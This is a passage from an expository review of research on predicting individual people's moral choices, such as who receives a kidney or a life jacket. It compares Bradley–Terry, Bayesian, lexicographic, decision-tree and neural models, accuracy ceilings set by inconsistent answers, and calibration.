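| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
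| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with weights that changed between sessions |

For the last group, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift", its measure of how far a person's weights have moved. The measure adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only rise or stay level. Someone whose true weights never changed would also show an increase, because each session's estimates contain new errors. So the correlation doesn't show that these people moved steadily towards different values.

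Both kinds of instability made people harder to predict. For each person, the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model, with a neural network computing the scores, on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. A language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the individual models for every group.

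The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors showed a small but statistically significant rise with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. If the extended paper's regressions use natural logarithms, each doubling of that number added between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points. The least stable group started 6 to 16 points above the most stable one. Over a week or so, how noisy a person's answers are seems to matter much more for prediction than how old the answers are.

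### The ceiling on accuracy

If people don't always repeat their own answers, no model can predict all of them. Suppose the constant-error model holds with error rate e, even when a question is repeated. Two answers to the same question disagree when exactly one is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

$$d = 2e(1-e), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

Even a model that represents a person's preference perfectly will mispredict the answers the person gets wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − e, where e is the person's error rate. Disagreement of 6% between repeated answers implies an error rate of 3% and a ceiling of 97%, while disagreement of 20% implies 11% and 89%.

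Those two figures don't apply to *Moral Change or Noise?*, because its formula, like the one in the Boerstler study, counts departures from a person's more frequent answer instead of disagreements between two answers. The paper describes participants as changing their response 6–20% of the time. That range is already an estimate of e, so the ceiling is about 94% on the most stable question and 80% on the least stable one. If everyone had the same error rate, two answers chosen at random would disagree about 11% of the time on the most stable question and 32% on the least stable.

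| Study | What the rate measures | Rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Two answers on opposite sides | 8–20% | 96–89% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, three divisive questions | Departures from the usual answer | 12–14% | 88–86% |
| *Moral Change or Noise?* | Departures from the usual answer | 6–20% | 94–80% |

These ceilings can be too high. The disagreement formula assumes that everyone has the same error rate. If 72% of people always give the same answer and 28% choose between two answers at random, two answers from the same person disagree 14% of the time on average and the ceiling is 86%, but the formula gives 92%. Counting departures from a person's usual answer can also underestimate the error rate, because the researcher identifies the usual answer from the same data. Someone who answers a question six times by tossing a coin will depart from their more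 common answer 34% of the time on average, although their true error rate is 50%.

Ceilings on a model's accuracy can also be too low if they are based only on how often a person departs from their usual answer. A person who picks A six times and then B four times departs from their usual answer 40% of the time, but a model that always repeats the person's last answer would make only one mistake in the nine answers after the first. A model that knows the context can also beat the ceiling when answers depend on context. Correlated errors can make a person's answers look stable. If someone remembers a mistaken answer and repeats it, a model can predict that answer while being wrong about their preference.

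A ceiling on accuracy applies only to questions like those used to estimate it. Accuracy can be higher on a random set of patients if more of the choices are easy. Other kinds of judgment may be much less stable. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same chatbot responses again after three days, they preferred the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better.

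Predictive accuracy has the lowest ceiling on close calls. An active learner still tends to ask them, because they best reveal how someone trades one feature against another. Keswani and colleagues had already found that the advantage of active learning depends on how much people's preferences and answers vary.

### Preferences that depend on past decisions

A person's answer may also change because the situation has changed. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, give the example of staff at a New Orleans hospital after a storm. The staff at first favoured the most vulnerable patients, but over several days they moved towards doing the most good overall. A model with one fixed score per patient would treat this change as inconsistency.

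Chen and colleagues modelled an epidemic in which officials give out a limited cure in phases. In their model, the value a person places on the situation is

$$R = \sum_i w_i \min(x_i, c_i)$$

where x is the share of group i that has received the cure, w is the group's weight, and c is the level at which the person thinks the group has had enough. Suppose someone gives caregivers a weight of 30 and a threshold of 0.4, and elderly people a weight of 20 and a threshold of 0.8. If the groups don't overlap, curing another 10% of caregivers is at first worth 3, compared with 2 for the elderly. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the person picks caregivers 73% of the time. Once half of the caregivers have the cure, treating more of them adds nothing and the figure drops to 12%, although the weights and thresholds are the same.

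The learner starts with a prior over w and c and updates them together. Suppose the weights are known and the caregivers' threshold is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 under the prior. With half of the caregivers cured, the person chooses the elderly. That answer has a probability of 0.88 if the threshold is 0.4 and 0.27 if it is 0.8, so the probability that the threshold is 0.4 rises from 0.50 to 0.77.

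Chen and colleagues tried this with 33 online workers, who each answered 20 questions about six overlapping groups and explained every choice. On average, caregivers came first when few people had the cure. The elderly and people who had followed public-health advice became more important as more people got it. The researchers judged the inferred priorities consistent with the written explanations, but they claim no statistical significance. They also remark that the average reward for each group levels off as more of its members get the cure, which fits intuition, but their formula can't produce any other shape when the weights are positive.

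### Which answer to follow

When a person's early and late answers differ, the latest may be the better guide because they may have learned something or thought more carefully. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers. But they may also have been tired, which would make the earlier answers better evidence, and the choices alone don't show which happened.

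Averaging a person's answers is less affected by random error than using only the latest one. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. But if someone picks A three times, then changes their mind and picks B twice, the majority is still A.

The drift model covers both approaches. Suppose the learner's estimate of A's utility minus B's after one session is 1, with a variance of 0.5, and a second session alone gives an estimate of −1, with a variance of 1. If utilities don't drift, the combined estimate is 0.33, which still favors A. If drift adds 2 to the variance between sessions, the combined estimate is −0.43, which favors B. The evidence suggests little steady drift over one or two weeks, so averaging is the better default for answers that close together. Nobody in these studies answered the same questions months or years apart,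 when real changes of mind should be more common.

For a decision as serious as who gets a kidney, it is better to ask again if there is time. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days. The system could also show the person their conflicting answers and ask why they differ, which might reveal a slip, a new consideration or a near tie. But people may invent a reason or stick to one answer just to appear consistent. If the person turns out to be indifferent, either choice represents them equally well, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the two patients.

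## How simpler models compare on moral choices

When a person's answers vary this much, a simple model may predict them about as well as a full posterior does. Simple models are also quicker to fit, and the person can often read the resulting rule and object to it.

### Four rivals and a fourth patient

Suppose the person has picked A over B and B over C, and a fourth patient, D, also needs the kidney. D is 30, has five drinks a day and has skin cancer in remission. Four simple models could predict whether the person would choose C or D:

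- One model for everybody applies the same weights to every person. Here it uses the weights from the pooled kidney survey: 2.66 for being 30, 2.27 for light drinking and 1.44 for no history of cancer.
- Logistic regression for each person uses a linear utility and the Bradley–Terry rule, with weights fitted only to that person's answers. This version has a squared penalty on large weights.
- A lexicographic rule decides by the most important feature on which the patients differ and ignores the rest. Boerstler and colleagues gave a rule of this kind to simulated participants: more dependents, then less alcohol, then less criminal history, then more years of life gained.
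- A decision tree is a flow chart in which the answer to one question about the patients determines the next question.

| Model | What it has learned | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | Nothing from this person | C, 74% |
| Logistic regression | 0.40 for being 30, 0 for light drinking, −0.40 for no history of cancer | D, 69% |
| Lexicographic rule | Age first, then drinking, then cancer | D |
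| Decision tree | Pick the younger patient if the ages differ, otherwise the lighter drinker | D |

The two answers are most informative under the lexicographic rule because it rests on the strongest assumptions. If youth, light drinking and good health each count in a patient's favour, "A over B" shows that drinking takes priority over cancer, and "B over C" shows that age takes priority over drinking. Provided neither answer was a mistake, this gives the full order of age, drinking, then cancer, which determines the choice for every possible pair.

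The regression has no built-in assumption about which value of a feature is better. It treats a history of cancer as an advantage because the person picked A, who has had cancer, over B, who hasn't. The tree in the table is only one of several that fit the person's two answers. Another has a special branch for patients who differ on all three features, and that branch could favour C.

### Where these models overlap with Bayesian ones

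Logistic regression with a squared penalty chooses the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$$

where a_t is the person's answer to question t. Now take a Bayesian learner whose prior on each weight is normal, with mean 0 and variance τ². The negative logarithm of its posterior is the same expression with λ = 1/τ², plus a constant. The regression therefore finds the peak of the Bayesian posterior, and a stronger penalty is the same thing as a narrower prior.

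The regression predicts from the weight at the posterior's peak, while the Bayesian method averages over the whole posterior. In the earlier example of a single answer and a prior with standard deviation 5, the peak is at a weight of 2.3, so the regression gives a 91% chance that the person would answer a similar question the same way. Averaging gives 85%, because the weight could be much smaller than 2.3.

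Both methods predict the same answer, as they usually do. If the posterior is normal, averaging over it moves each predicted probability towards 50% but never past 50%. A study that only counts correct predictions would then give the two methods identical scores, even if one is badly overconfident.

The second overlap is between weights and lexicographic rules. If a patient gets 4 points for being 30, 2 for light drinking and 1 for no history of cancer, then A has 6 points, B has 5, D has 4 and C has 3. Age decides whenever the ages differ, because the other two features are worth only 3 points together. The same method works for any number of yes-or-no features if each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones, so seven features could have weights of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

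These weights reproduce the rule's ordering but not its pattern of errors. With Bradley–Terry noise, the person picks D over C 73% of the time and the best patient over the worst 99.9% of the time, whereas a lexicographic rule with a constant error rate makes a mistake equally likely in both choices. A normal prior with equal variance for every weight also makes such a steep series of weights improbable, so penalised regression may need many answers to estimate them.

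Non-lexicographic weights can be almost impossible to tell apart from a lexicographic rule. The pooled weights of 2.66, 2.27 and 1.44 agree with the rule "age, drinking, cancer" on 27 of the 28 possible pairs of patients. The exception is C against D, where C's two advantages together outweigh D's youth.

A lexicographic rule is an alternative to additive utility, and a learner can compute a full posterior over either one. Three features have six possible orders of importance. With equal priors and a 10% error rate, the judgments "A over B" and "B over C" give the order "age, drinking, cancer" a probability of 0.69, the same as for the ordering ABC in the first worked example. The probability that the person ranks D above C is 0.76, because D wins whenever age comes first.

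A comparison between models tests the part that differs between them. Comparing a shared model with separate ones tests pooling, as Kim and colleagues' benchmarks did for the Moral Machine. Changing the penalty tests the prior. Replacing the posterior's peak with an average over the posterior tests whether tracking uncertainty helps, and replacing weights with a lexicographic rule tests the form of utility.

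### The life jacket test

The 2022 life jacket study tested the form of utility directly. Mohsin and colleagues described each passenger by seven features: age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of survival without the jacket, and how much the jacket would raise that chance. They fitted several models separately to each of the 673 participants, using that person's 30 pairwise preferences.

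In their lexicographic models, the researchers assumed that preferences on each feature run in one direction. Someone could favour the young or the old, for example, but not the middle-aged. The researchers first tried every possible rule and found the one that best fitted each person's answers. On average, the best rule matched 79.8% of a person's answers.

Trying every rule quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so the researchers also wrote a faster learning algorithm. For each feature and direction, it calculates how often that feature alone would have given the right answer. It then picks one at random, favouring those that would have been right more often, removes the comparisons the chosen feature explains, and repeats with the remaining features. The researchers ran it several times and kept the rule that fitted best.

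Held-out accuracy comes from five-fold cross-validation. Each model is fitted to about 24 of a person's preferences and tested on the other six, and the split rotates until every preference has been in the test set once.

| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.84 | 0.65 |
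| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that lexicographic rules perform about as well as the more complex models and suggest that people may use such rules instead of calculating utilities. The first claim is fair because the gap is only about two percentage points, though it is probably not chance, since it rests on some 20,000 predictions. The second claim doesn't follow, because additive weights can agree with a lexicographic rule on nearly every question.

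The learning algorithm may also have put lexicographic rules at a slight disadvantage. As the researchers describe it, the algorithm removes only the comparisons that the chosen feature predicts correctly. The comparisons it predicts incorrectly stay in the data and influence the order of the later features, even though the finished rule will never use those features to decide these comparisons.

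### Why a good fit can predict badly

The two-layer network matched 90% of the answers it was trained on but only 64% of new ones. A flexible model can fit a person's mistakes along with their preferences, and the mistakes don't carry over to new questions.

Lexicographic rules can have this problem too, even though they are simple. Seven features can be put in 5,040 orders and each feature can run in two directions, which gives 645,120 possible rules. Some of them will match many of a person's answers by luck. Suppose someone answers 30 questions by tossing a coin, and the two passengers differ on all seven features every time. The first feature then decides every question, so the rules make only 14 distinct sets of predictions. The best of these would match about 66% of the coin tosses on average. If the passengers tied on some features, later features would decide some questions, which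 would probably raise this figure.

Mohsin and colleagues compare their 79.8% with random guessing, but the fairer comparison is with a figure like 66%. The held-out accuracy of 62% confirms that the answers still follow a real pattern, but the pattern is much weaker than a fit of 80% suggests.

Thirty answers are also too few to identify the whole rule. Choosing one rule from 645,120 takes 19.3 bits, and a pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit, so a learner needs at least 20 error-free answers. With a 10% error rate, each answer supplies at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about 37. The survey's questions were random, so the actual number would be higher. To predict well, a learner must get the first few features right, but it doesn't need to know the order of the least important ones, since these rarely affect the choice.

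Careless answers could account for some of the low accuracy. The instructions said the whole survey should take five to seven minutes, which leaves around 20 seconds for each life-or-death scenario. The study didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so the 64% can't be compared with an accuracy ceiling like those in the previous section.

#### Stated importance

After the scenarios, participants rated the importance of each feature from 0 to 10. Mohsin and colleagues compared the order of these ratings with the order of features in each person's best-fitting rule. The average Kendall correlation was 0.37, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If there were no ties, the two orders would agree on an average of about 14 of the 21 pairs of features, compared with 10 or 11 by chance.

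Participants tended to rate gender and income as unimportant, but many of the best-fitting rules put one or both above the two survival chances. The researchers suspect that people overlooked the survival figures when judging actual passengers. The rules may instead be wrong, because a rule chosen from so many to fit 30 noisy answers will often have features in the wrong order.

The team also turned each person's ratings into a lexicographic rule, using the directions that fitted best. These rules matched 65.2% of the answers. The researchers cite the gap between 65.2% and 79.8% as a reason to learn from scenarios instead of ratings. But both figures measure fit to answers already seen, and the best-fitting rule had far more freedom to adapt to them. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of rule on held-out answers.

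#### Predicting the group

The researchers then used the individual models to predict group decisions in 29 scenarios that several people had answered. Under plurality voting, where the passenger with the most first places wins, the lexicographic models predicted 52% of winners and logistic regression 62%. Under the Borda rule, which awards points for every position in a ranking, the figures were 59% and 38%. With 29 scenarios, a ten-point gap is about three scenarios, so these results can't show which model predicts group decisions better.

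### Predicting the average answer

With millions of answers, researchers can also ask how much of people's moral choice any model can predict. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They started with a very simple utility function and added to it, testing each version on a held-out fifth of the data.

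| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every character counts the same | 57.1% |
| People have one weight and animals another | 63.0% |
| Each of the 20 kinds of character has its own weight | 73.2% |
| The same, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| The same, plus six principles for types of dilemma | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

All but the last are logistic choice models. To find out what the fourth model lacked, the researchers looked for dilemmas where the neural network did much better. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve and hit a cat that is crossing legally. The fourth model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, because it added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally. The network predicted 80%, and the actual figure was 78%.

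Most people evidently save a human over an animal even when both penalties apply, so the team added a principle for such dilemmas. They also added five others, for choices between old and young, more and fewer, fat and fit, male and female, and high and low status. With these additions, the model performed nearly as well as the network and remained easy to read.

Each model makes the same prediction for everyone who answers a given dilemma. If 70% of people would save the group on the left, the best such model predicts that choice for everyone and is wrong about the other 30%. A model with 77% accuracy can therefore still predict some individuals very badly. The 77% also can't be compared with the 64% from the life jacket study, where the models had to learn each person's priorities from about 24 answers.

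The same three researchers extended the work in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), this time testing the models on dilemmas left out of training. After four rounds of additions, the choice model and the network both reached 76.8% accuracy. A table listing the majority choice for every dilemma scored 80.4%, which the researchers used as an upper limit. This limit is somewhat too high because the table was built from the same answers it was tested on. If three people answer a dilemma by tossing coins, for example, their majority choice matches 75% of their own answers on average. A model of individuals could beat even an accurate version of this limit, because it can give different predictions for people who disagree.

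The follow-up study also shows where additive utilities fail. Under an additive utility, adding a woman to each side of a choice between an old woman and a girl should make no difference, because the extra women cancel out. In the Moral Machine data, it did make a difference when the girl's side was crossing illegally. People penalised the girl less when she was alone, perhaps because they don't hold a child responsible for breaking the law.

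Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people for new experiments testing this and two other patterns. Three of the four differences they expected between these choices were statistically significant, as was one of the eight they didn't expect. They also confirmed that people were less willing to save a criminal over a dog than to save other humans over a dog.

These studies provide little evidence about priors or posteriors, because a reasonable prior has almost no influence on a few dozen weights when there are millions of answers. The improvements came from changing the form of the utility function. However, the best model depended on the amount of data. The choice models performed well with datasets the size of a large laboratory experiment, and the neural network overtook them only with more than about 100,000 decisions.

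### How people say they decide

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it reaches its answers the way the person does. In the 20 interviews about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked people to imagine helping a hospital committee design the rules. Each person discussed which features should matter, then explained their choices in three comparisons.

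Half of the participants applied a threshold to a feature or treated it non-linearly in some other way. Several cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others gave waiting time more weight once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people survive on dialysis for an average of five to ten years. A linear utility can't represent either pattern.

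In difficult comparisons, eight people decided by a single feature, as in a lexicographic rule. Four others counted points for each patient, and some gave more points for the features they cared about most. One participant said that life expectancy came first and that dependents mattered only if the two patients' life expectancies were close.

That last strategy differs from a true lexicographic rule, in which even a tiny difference on the top feature decides the choice. Ignoring small differences can produce cycles. Suppose someone picks the patient who has waited longer if the gap is more than two years, and otherwise picks the patient who will gain more years of life.

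| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 10 |
| Z | 5 | 5 |

This person picks X over Y and Y over Z because the waiting times in each pair are close, but picks Z over X because Z has waited four years longer. No set of utilities or lexicographic rule can reproduce these choices, but a decision tree can if it uses the differences between patients.

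Keswani and colleagues conclude that neither linear models nor existing rule-based ones capture these processes well. Rules can represent thresholds, but covering every situation might take too many of them, and the rules would have to differ from person to person. The researchers suggest combining the two kinds of model, for example by using a linear model when the person's rules don't settle a case.

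They also argue that a model people can understand doesn't necessarily decide as people do. A short list of weights is easy to read, but it could misdescribe someone who uses thresholds. But the interviews give some support to weights. When the interviewers showed people five descriptions of ways to decide, many chose "assign weights and add them up" as the closest to their own, though they could give only relative weights, not exact ones.

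This is evidence about how people explain their choices, which may differ from how they make them. During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. Each person made three comparisons, too few to test whether models based on these explanations would predict better.

### Models that process features first

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model around these explanations. It first transforms each feature with a function learned for that person, then adds up the results:

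$$P(x > y) = \sigma\left(\sum_k \left[h_k(x_k) - h_k(y_k)\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and h_k is the transformation for feature k. If h_k is a straight line for every feature, the model is ordinary logistic regression. For someone who cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many, h would be 0 for no dependents and 1 for any other number. In a more flexible version, the value of one feature can change the transformations of the others.

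The researchers derive this form from a few conditions on choice probabilities. They describe the conditions as weaker than the classical ones because none directly requires a utility function. However, their theorem shows that the first three together imply that one exists. Every patient gets a single score, so the model can't reproduce a cycle like the one with X, Y and Z.

The researchers fitted the model to data from 55 of the participants in the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, using 70% of each person's answers for training. They also simulated five people who followed rules taken from the interviews. The table gives the average accuracy on the remaining 30% for some of the models they compared.

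| Model | First kidney study (15 people) | Second kidney study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Transformed features | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Transforming the features improved on logistic regression by at most one point for real people. The benefit was clearer for the simulated people, who did use thresholds. Real people may rely on thresholds less than the interviews suggest, or their thresholds may rarely change the answer. Of the five models in the table, decision trees did worst in both kidney studies, although a tree can represent any of these rules.

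The transformed features are more useful as a description. For one participant, the first dependent counted much more than the second, and extra years of life mattered only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression identified the most important features but missed both patterns. The model predicted 78% of this person's held-out answers, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a tree.

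Such a description is hard to check for a real person, because nobody knows their true rule, but for simulated people the method recovered the thresholds that the researchers had built in. One simulated person gave a point to any patient with dependents, a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, and a point to whichever patient would gain more years of life. The model's thresholds for the first two features are right, but it can only approximate this person's reasoning because the last part doesn't fit its form. If patients gain 5, 10 and 15 years, each of the three pairs should differ by one point, but if h(10) − h(5) and h(15) − h(10) are both 1, then h(15) − h(5) has to be 2.

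The accuracies of around 0.90 are much higher than those in the life jacket study. Most of the difference is probably due to the data, since the methods were similar. Participants in the kidney studies saw patients with only four or five features and answered far more questions. Some questions were also repeats, which would make prediction easier if the same question appeared in both the training and test data.

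### Showing people what the model inferred

People can correct a model's description of them if they can read it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people, who each made 20 choices about everyday moral dilemmas, judging which of two actions was more ethical or understandable.

These dilemmas were short texts with no list of features. A language model can turn each action into 4,096 numbers, but 20 choices are too few to estimate a weight for each. The researchers therefore had a language model write reasons for and against various actions and group those reasons into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, privacy and efficiency. They then worked out how to score any action on each dimension from its 4,096 numbers, which left only ten weights to estimate for each person.

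A third of the participants only made choices. The other 297 also saw what the model had inferred from each choice, such as that they cared about privacy. One group could affirm or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale. The researchers averaged this feedback into a rough estimate of each weight, θ̄, and then found the weights θ that minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

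The two penalties together are equivalent to a normal prior with mean μθ̄/(λ + μ) and variance 1/(λ + μ). For example, if λ and μ are both 1 and the feedback suggests a weight of 0.8, the prior for that weight has mean 0.4 and variance 0.5. The method is the same kind of penalised regression as before, with a prior mean based on what the person said about themselves. It finds only the peak of the posterior, and the researchers leave to future work the task of choosing questions based on posterior uncertainty.

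This prior is also unusual because it depends on the person's answers. The inferences come from the person's choices, so when someone affirms an inference, the model partly counts the same evidence twice.

| Group | People | What the researchers compared | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 153 | Ten named dimensions against ten random ones | 8.1 points |
| Affirm or remove | 146 | With feedback against without it | 4.5 points |
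| Change the strength | 151 | With feedback against without it | 2.3 points |

The largest gain came from using named, meaningful dimensions, before any corrections. The random dimensions are a weak baseline because they may lose most of what matters to people. The named dimensions also did somewhat better than a stronger baseline, the ten dimensions that capture the most variation between actions.

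The other two gains are in addition to the gain from the named dimensions. Affirming or removing inferences seems to have helped more than adjusting their strength, but the groups contained different people and the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. The feedback helped most after the first few choices and less as more came in, as one would expect of a prior.

People also preferred the summaries of their values that used their feedback. This is weak evidence that the summaries were accurate, because people may like a description that they helped to write. In a parallel experiment on films, affirming and removing inferences didn't improve accuracy, yet participants preferred the resulting summaries by an even larger margin.

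### Calibration, data and the missing test

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% chance occur about 80% of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure this, but it matters if the system has to decide when to ask another question or leave the choice to a person.

One common measure is the log score, the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred. Lower is better, and giving each of two answers a 50% probability scores 0.69. Suppose a neural network is right 64% of the time, as in the life jacket study, but always gives its chosen answer a 90% probability because that was its accuracy in training. It would score 0.90, worse than the 50% guess. A lexicographic rule that is right 62% of the time and gives its chosen answer a 62% probability would score 0.66. Mohsin and colleagues reported only accuracy, so it isn't known how well calibrated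 their models were.

| Model | Source of its probabilities | What a person can check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | Choice rates in the group | One set of weights, not their own | None from a new person |
| Logistic regression per person | One best set of weights, so often overconfident after few answers | A weight for each feature | Few with a good prior, otherwise many |
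| Lexicographic rule | A separate error rate | An ordered list of features | Few if the person really follows such a rule |
| Decision tree | The share of each answer in a branch | A flow chart, if it is small | More than logistic regression in the kidney studies |
| Neural network | The network's output, which may need correcting | Very little | Over 100,000 pooled decisions to beat simple models in the Moral Machine |
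| Full posterior per person | An average over all plausible weights or rules | The weights or rules and how uncertain they are | As for the same model without a posterior, but safer with few answers |

None of these studies compares a full-posterior model of each person with a lexicographic rule on the same moral choices. Mohsin and colleagues tested lexicographic rules but no Bayesian model. Cousins and colleagues compared about a dozen models, none of which was lexicographic or had a full posterior. Kim and colleagues tested a hierarchical Bayesian model, but compared it only with models that used additive weights.

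A direct test would need at least four models: additive weights and lexicographic rules, each with a single best fit and with a full posterior. Otherwise, if a Bayesian model with additive weights beat a single lexicographic rule, researchers couldn't tell whether the posterior or the weights made the difference. They would fit all four models to the same small number of answers from each person, then compare log scores and accuracy on new questions. Some of those questions should be repeated to measure how predictable each person is.

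The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of models. In the kidney example, a person who follows the rule "age, drinking, cancer" with a 10% error rate picks D over C 90% of the time, while a person with the pooled weights does so only 26% of the time. A single choice of D therefore favours the rule by 3.5 to 1, and a single choice of C favours the weights by 7.4 to 1. On the other 27 pairs, both models predict the same choice and differ only in how often they predict mistakes, so a test on randomly chosen pairs could easily find them equally accurate.
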